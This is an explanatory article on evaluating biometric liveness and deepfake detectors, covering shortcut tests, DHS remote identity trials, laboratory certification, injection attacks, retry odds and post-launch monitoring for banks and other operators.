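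If the test confirms a shortcut, the developer can collect or process genuine and attack samples in the same way, retrain the detector and repeat the test. Recompressing the whole dataset with identical settings may not be enough, because traces of the original compression can survive. Making new recordings of genuine users and attacks through the same app avoids this problem.

### Erased evidence and unfamiliar input

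An error rate can also rise because the change hid real evidence or produced a sample unlike anything in the training data. Sahidullah and colleagues' noise experiments give a rough idea of the size of each effect. AASIST's EER was about 1.6% on the original data, 4.1% when all the training and test recordings had added noise, and 14.7% when only the test recordings did. The noise was unrelated to the class in both noisy conditions, so a shortcut based on noise can't explain the increases. Most of the increase to 14.7% seems to come from unfamiliarity, since the EER was only 4.1% when the detector had trained on noisy speech.

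Simple models can be even more sensitive. Chettri and colleagues removed the final silence from the training recordings but not from the test recordings, so the ordinary, unedited test audio was unlike the training data. The EERs of two GMMs rose from 9% and 10% to 55% and 58%.

Rubio and colleagues removed everything below 2 kHz, and their results show how hard these effects are to separate. When they filtered both classes, the cost rose for all five detectors, by as much as 71 times for RB-24. They conclude that the filter had hidden genuine evidence. But when they filtered only the fakes, three of the five detectors did better than before. Those three apparently tended to classify filtered speech as fake, possibly just because the sound was unfamiliar.

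The added silence has a similar weakness, because four seconds is far longer than the silences in the training data and about as long as an entire training input. If a detector averages its evidence over the whole recording, the extra silence would also dilute any traces of synthesis. Adding half a second, one second and two seconds as well would show whether errors already rise at realistic lengths.

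### Cues that nobody suspects

The method only tests properties that somebody has thought of. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) reports that detectors may learn to recognise a speech synthesizer's voice instead of more general signs of synthesis. Adding or trimming silence would not reveal this. Even closely related cues need separate tests. If Müller and Debus had tried only the WavMark watermark, they would have found no problem with the commercial detector, which flagged none of the 100 genuine clips that carried it.

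Changing one cue at a time can also miss a shortcut when two cues occur together. Suppose the laboratory with the blue curtain also has flickering lights, and the detector flags a recording if it finds either. Removing only one of them changes nothing, because the detector still finds the other. Unless the tester also removed both together, they would wrongly conclude that the detector uses neither. Ten suspected cues make 45 pairs to test. Sahidullah and colleagues changed only one property at a time and left combinations to future work.

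## Live trials, laboratory certification and monitoring in use

A test on stored recordings covers only what somebody has already recorded. In a live trial, people use real phones, and the system must judge whatever the cameras capture. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, distinguish three kinds of biometric test. A technology test, such as the offline evaluation by NIST (2023), runs software on a fixed set of samples. A scenario test captures new samples from recruited people in a simulation of the intended use, and an operational test takes place in the real setting. Scenario and operational tests are closer to actual use, but they cost more and are harder to repeat.

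### Lighting, phones and automatic capture

In September 2024, Howard and colleagues ran a scenario test for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They had 634 volunteers take selfies with three phones, then ran nine commercial passive detectors on the images. The vendors had configured the detectors to flag 1% of genuine images. For some pictures, staff guided the volunteer and checked the result, either in office lighting or in near darkness. For others, an app took the picture automatically without staff help. The table gives the BPCER of five of the detectors, each on the phone where it did worst.

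| Detector | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The benchmark was a BPCER below 3% on every phone. Seven of the nine detectors met it in office light, four met it with automatic capture, and only G met it in low light. A buyer who tested only in office light would have seen no difference between C and G, but in low light C rejected 66% of people using the iPhone and 4% of those using the Samsung.

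Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results. It predicts that a typical detector with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light would reach 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The automatically captured pictures also had warmer, more frontal lighting, so the effect of automatic capture can't be separated from that of the lighting. Only about half the volunteers took part in the low-light test, so G's 2% comes from about six people, and its true rate could be above the benchmark.

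The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show which detector is most secure. But poor capture conditions can lead to missed attacks indirectly. Nearly all presentations in normal use are genuine, and Howard and colleagues warn that if a system rejects too many of them, its owner may feel pressure to loosen the threshold. If the threshold is loosened for everybody, the detector also misses more attacks in good light.

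### Retries and testers who adapt

An attacker whose first attempt fails can often try again. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) notes that people who attack online identity checks work in private, at little cost, and can make repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

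If attempts are independent and the APCER is 1.7%, an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past the detector at least once in three attempts and a 58% chance in 50. Showing the same photo again under the same conditions raises the chance by less, because a detector that caught it once will probably catch it again. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than these figures.

Genuine users retry too. If each attempt has an independent 6% chance of failing, only 0.02% of users will fail three times in a row. But a detector that rejects someone in a dark room will probably reject them on every retry. Testers should therefore apply the product's real limit on attempts, and report error rates for whole transactions as well as for single attempts.

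In a fixed test, the tester prepares all the attacks in advance. In an adaptive test, they start with one class of attack, see how the system responds, and change the fake or the way they present it. A tester who sees the detector's score after each attempt can tell whether a change helped even when the attack fails, but one who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" learns much less from a failure. A laboratory may give its testers the scores to save time, but its results then apply to an attacker who knows more than most.

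The most useful result of an adaptive test is how much time, money and skill it took to find an attack that works repeatedly. The share of attempts that succeeded means little, since the tester made most of them while still searching. The outcome also depends on who does the testing. Finding a working attack proves that the weakness exists, but a better team might still find one after another team has failed.

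### The 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally

In 2025, DHS tested 18 commercial detectors, six active and 12 passive, at the Maryland Test Facility. Vendors began announcing their results in March 2026. According to Paravision (2026), one of the companies that took part, the trial involved 645 volunteers and three classes of attack. Class A covered printouts and screen replays, class B masks and cutout photos, and class C attacks that need special hardware or a larger budget.

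Only the active half was a full live trial, in which volunteers went through the whole capture process. The passive systems processed images that the testers had already collected. "Active" also had a wider meaning than usual, since the active group included a system from the company Identy.io that requires no gestures from the user.

DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. The table shows how many systems met or beat the thresholds, as reported in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

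| Threshold | Active (of 6) | Passive (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| BPCER (5%) | 2 | 8 |
| APCER | 3 | 1 |
| All measures | 1 | 1 |

All 12 passive systems also met the threshold for processing time. Active systems had to meet thresholds for transaction time and user satisfaction. The next table shows the best-documented results.

| System | Group | APCER | BPCER | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% | 18 seconds |
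| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |

Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the APCER threshold. The company says the next best passive system had an APCER eight times as high, or about 14%. A buyer who looked only at false alarms would have found eight passive systems acceptable, seven of which let through too many attacks.

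Identy.io's system stopped every attack but missed the BPCER threshold by one percentage point. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that it met three of its four goals, while no other system met more than one. A bank that would lose a lot from each successful attack might reasonably choose it over the two systems that met every threshold. How much better 0% is than 1.7% depends on how many independent attacks each figure is based on.

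The company's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), gives a BPCER of 3.4% on Android and about 6% on iOS, so the published figure reflects the worse platform. It also mentions earlier laboratory tests of the company's face technology, with a BPCER of 0%. The product may have changed between the tests, but a buyer who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected no false alarms.

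Paravision describes its system as about ten times faster than the best active one, Idemia's, but the two times measure different things. Paravision's 2.3 seconds is how long its software took to process an existing image, while Idemia's 23 seconds includes the time a person took to complete the capture.

A more expensive attack isn't always harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the company's active system blocked all class A and B attacks, while its passive system blocked all class C attacks but failed to meet the APCER threshold overall. The passive system's failures must therefore have been on cheaper attacks. An operator who ran both might stop all three classes, but each system falsely rejects up to 5% of genuine users, so together they could reject nearly 10%.

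### Comparing one trial with the next

DHS had run a similar trial in 2024 with six active and 15 passive systems. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* gives the benchmarks as below 3% for both BPCER and APCER. None of the active systems met the BPCER benchmark, with rates ranging from 3.5% to 58.6%. Two active systems met it in 2025, but by then it was 5%, and one of them had a rate of 4.8%, which would have missed the 2024 benchmark. Comparing the number of passes would therefore exaggerate any improvement.

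Attack results from 2024 varied just as widely. DHS scored each active system separately on iOS and Android, which gave 12 combinations. Ten met the benchmark for class A attacks, but only six did for classes B and C. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that testers made more than 1,200 attacks, and that two active and two passive systems stopped all of them. One system missed 88% of screen and printout attacks, although the median miss rate was 2%. Active systems wrongly rejected 20% of people aged 46 or over, compared with 9% of younger adults.

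DHS published both sets of results under aliases. Companies with good results have more reason to identify themselves, so the named systems are probably better than average. Incode, for example, which identified itself, had the second-lowest APCER in the 2025 passive group. The 2025 results are evidence that a product like Paravision's exists, but they don't help a buyer whose supplier has stayed anonymous. Singal reports that DHS plans to name the participants starting with the third rally. This would help buyers, though it may discourage weaker vendors from entering.

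DHS opened applications for the second rally in September 2026. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the rally extends the programme to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes. Singal describes benchmarks for document checks, face matching, PAD and deepfake detection, along with harder datasets and recurring tests. The harder data will make the results difficult to compare with those from 2025, unless DHS also repeats some of the old attacks. Recurring tests should help because vendors keep updating their products after a trial ends.

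### What a laboratory certificate covers

Vendors can also pay an independent laboratory to test a product under ISO/IEC 30107-3. The standard sets no pass mark, so laboratories and certification schemes set their own, usually for numbered levels of increasingly difficult attacks. Identy.io equates Levels 1 and 2 with the rally's classes A and B. Level 3 is newer and uses harder attacks.

For each level, the laboratory has to limit its testers' time, budget, skills and equipment. Suppose a skilled tester would need 40 hours on average to find a product's weakness, with the same chance of finding it in every hour. A tester who stops after eight hours has an 18% chance of finding it, so the product passes 82% of the time. If 100 equally skilled criminals each spend eight hours on it, at least one will almost certainly find the weakness and can then tell the others.

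If a laboratory requires no misses in 300 independent attacks, a detector with a true APCER of 0.5% passes 22% of the time. A vendor that submits the same detector four times has a 63% chance of passing at least once. Buyers should ask how many times the vendor took the test and what it changed between attempts.

The full test report is much more informative than the certificate. iBeta's *PAD Level 1 Test Report* (2020), for an Innovatrics product, names the exact iOS and Android versions and warns that a modified system may give different results. A bank that installs a later version, or sets a different threshold, is using a system the laboratory did not test. The laboratory may also have used only a few phones and a small group of genuine users.

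Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation* describes similar advice from BixeLab, a laboratory that sells these evaluations. A Level 3 result applies to the stated attacks and approach, and to the implementation tested. BixeLab cites Aware as a company that passed after a series of evaluations. In the DHS rally, neither of Aware's entries reportedly stopped all three classes of attack. The versions and attacks may differ, so this doesn't contradict the laboratory result, but a Level 3 pass doesn't prove that a product stops every easier attack.

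Buyers still have good reason to require a certificate. It means that a tester from outside the company has at least tried to defeat the product with physical attacks, which a vendor's own accuracy figure doesn't guarantee. Even the lowest certification level should exclude a product like the one that missed 88% of screens and printouts in 2024. A certificate also gives buyers a clear condition to put in a contract.

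Buyers may treat the minimum for certification as sufficient. Vendors can also learn which attacks a laboratory uses and tune their detectors to them. Laboratories can reduce this problem by changing some of the attacks each year and keeping them secret until the test, as NIST did.

### Injection tests and the European deadline

A PAD certificate doesn't cover injection attacks. An injected video may have no paper edge, screen texture or loudspeaker distortion, so it can lack all the cues a presentation attack detector relies on. A vendor can stop such an attack if the app detects that the video didn't come from a real camera, or if the software recognises the content as fake.

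A laboratory should test these defences separately as well as together. A product might block every injection in a test because it recognises the one tool the testers used to replace the camera feed. In that case, the test does not measure how well the product recognises deepfakes, and an attacker with a different tool may get through. The testers can measure this by disabling the tool detection and feeding in the same videos again.

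Injection should also be treated differently because it can be done at scale. Someone wearing a mask has to sit in front of a phone for every attempt, but an attacker who has found a way to inject video can automate the attempts. An APCER of 1% may be tolerable when attackers make ten attempts a day and disastrous when they make 10,000.

*IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) reports that Idemia's product blocked every injection attack in a laboratory test and that few companies have confirmed compliance. *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* (Mayhew, 2026) finds that the number of qualified laboratories is growing. The measurement methods are still developing, and Michigan Tech's *PREP0003810 Research Associate* (2026) advertises a NIST post to evaluate and improve the measurement of real-time deepfake detection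 and injection prevention.

In the European Union, some of this testing is becoming compulsory for qualified trust service providers, companies whose electronic signatures and similar services have a special legal status under the eIDAS regulation. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that these providers have until the end of 2026 to meet biometric testing rules from the standards body ETSI. The rules cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the matcher's performance, so a PAD certificate alone won't be enough.

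### The matcher and the rest of the system

An impostor who gets past the detector still has to match the victim's face. The standard's measure for a full system is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impostor attacks of one type that the system accepts.

Testers have to present each fake to the complete system to measure IAPAR, because multiplying APCER by the share of fakes that match can give the wrong figure. Suppose half of a laboratory's masks are well made. The detector misses 20% of the good masks and none of the bad ones, and the matcher accepts 90% of the good masks and 10% of the bad ones. Overall, the detector misses 10% of the masks and the matcher accepts 50%, so multiplying gives an IAPAR of 5%. The true figure is 0.5 × 20% × 90% = 9%, because only good masks get past the detector, and the matcher accepts most of those.

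A good matcher can make up for a weak detector against a generic mask that resembles nobody, but it offers little protection against a sharp photo of the victim. Matchers also vary. In the matching part of the 2025 rally, 10 of 16 systems met all the thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. In the 2024 trial, impostors who presented no fake but had the same demographic profile as their victim were ten times more successful than random impostors.

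Remote identity checks usually begin with an identity document, so an attacker can use a forged card with their own photo and show their real face. The detector should accept the face as genuine, and the matcher should match it to the card. In the rally's document track, Microblink's system accepted 0.88% of fake documents and Incode's accepted 13.79%. DHS tested documents, matching and PAD in separate tracks, so the results don't measure how often an attack on a complete product would succeed.

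### Why a low alarm rate can mislead

After launch, the operator sees how many presentations the detector rejects, but successful attacks look like ordinary logins. The table shows two hypothetical months for a bank with a million logins a month and a BPCER of 1%. In the second month, attackers switch to a method that the detector rarely catches.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine presentations | 999,000 | 990,000 |
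| Attacks | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| APCER | 10% | 91% |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,900 |
| Attacks caught | 900 | 900 |
| Total alarms | 10,890 | 10,800 |
| Attacks that get through | 100 | 9,100 |

The number of alarms falls slightly while successful attacks rise 91-fold. Staff could investigate every alarm in both months, correctly identify all 900 caught attacks, and still see no change. The alarm count depends on both the number of attacks and the share the detector misses, so the bank can't work out either one without other information.

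Fraud investigations are one source of evidence. When a customer reports a stolen account, staff can examine the login to try to establish whether the thief used a fake face, an injected video, a stolen phone or another method. This takes time, and the customer may not notice the theft for weeks. If the criminal opened an account for an invented person, there is no victim to report it, and the bank may record the loss as an unpaid loan.

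Fraud cases can still give a useful lower bound. If staff in the second month trace 400 thefts to missed attacks, the APCER must be at least 400 ÷ (400 + 900), or 31%. This is far below the true rate of 91% because staff have found only a small share of the misses, but it is high enough to show that something has gone badly wrong.

With a random audit, the bank doesn't have to wait for complaints. It selects accepted logins at random and checks them another way, such as by contacting the customer through details it already holds. In a sample of 1,000, it should expect about nine attacks in the second month and would probably find none in the first. The audit must not depend on the detector's score, or it will tend to miss the same attacks the detector missed. Audits become expensive when attacks are rare. If one accepted login in 100,000 is an attack, the bank would need to check about 300,000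 logins to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The bank can also attack its own live system. Testers present fakes, using accounts set up for the purpose, and count how many get through. Because they know which presentations are fake, they can calculate an APCER directly, though only for the attacks they try. These tests would detect a fault in the deployed system that laboratory testing could not have found, such as a server running the wrong threshold.

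The operator can spot some warning signs without knowing which presentations were attacks. It can track scores, retries and abandoned logins for each phone model and app version. A sudden change on one model suggests a problem with its camera or software. Many accounts accessed from one device, or dozens of attempts on one account, deserve investigation whatever the detector's scores. Stable figures are weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a small number of successful attacks would hardly change them.

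### When to test again

NIST recommends that forensic laboratories periodically reassess their deepfake detectors against new threats and run regression tests after software updates, repeating earlier tests to check that nothing has broken. The same routine makes sense for PAD, because an update that improves mask detection could make the detector worse at detecting attacks shown on screens.

The cheapest regression test runs the new model on a stored library of attacks and genuine presentations, and compares its results for each attack type with the old model's. The operator can do this before every release. The test won't reveal problems with phones released after the recordings, so new devices require new captures.

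Device changes deserve more attention than they usually get. In the model by Howard and colleagues, BPCER ranged from 0.3% to 6.3% within one standard deviation of the average vendor, and from 0.5% to 3.9% within one standard deviation of the average phone. Their test covered three phones, but an app may have to work on thousands. An operator can't test them all, but can start with the most common models and those with unusual rejection rates.

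A new attack should also trigger a live test, even if the software hasn't changed. Testers can reproduce the attack, vary it, and measure how often it works on the current system. Once the vendor has a fix, testers should try it on newly made fakes, not the ones the vendor used for training. They also need to measure BPCER again, since the vendor could have stopped the new attack simply by lowering the threshold for raising an alarm.

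### Fallback checks

Every detector rejects some genuine users, so an operator needs another way to let them in, such as a video call with trained staff, a visit to a branch or a different kind of login. The choice matters most for people the detector rejects repeatedly, such as the older users in the 2024 trial.

Attackers can use the fallback too. Suppose a face check accepts 1% of attacks, but anyone who fails it three times can log in with a code sent by text message. An attacker who has taken over the victim's phone number can fail the face check on purpose. Neither the low APCER nor a stricter threshold protects against this attacker. Testers should include the fallback when they attack the system.

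Fallback checks can also limit the damage from attacks the detector misses. A bank could require a second, independent check before a large transfer, delay payments to new recipients, or notify the customer through an existing contact address. If a fake face gets through 10% of the time and the second check independently stops 90% of attackers, 1% of attacks succeed. If both checks run on a phone the attacker controls, they aren't independent, and the share that succeed could be close to 10%.
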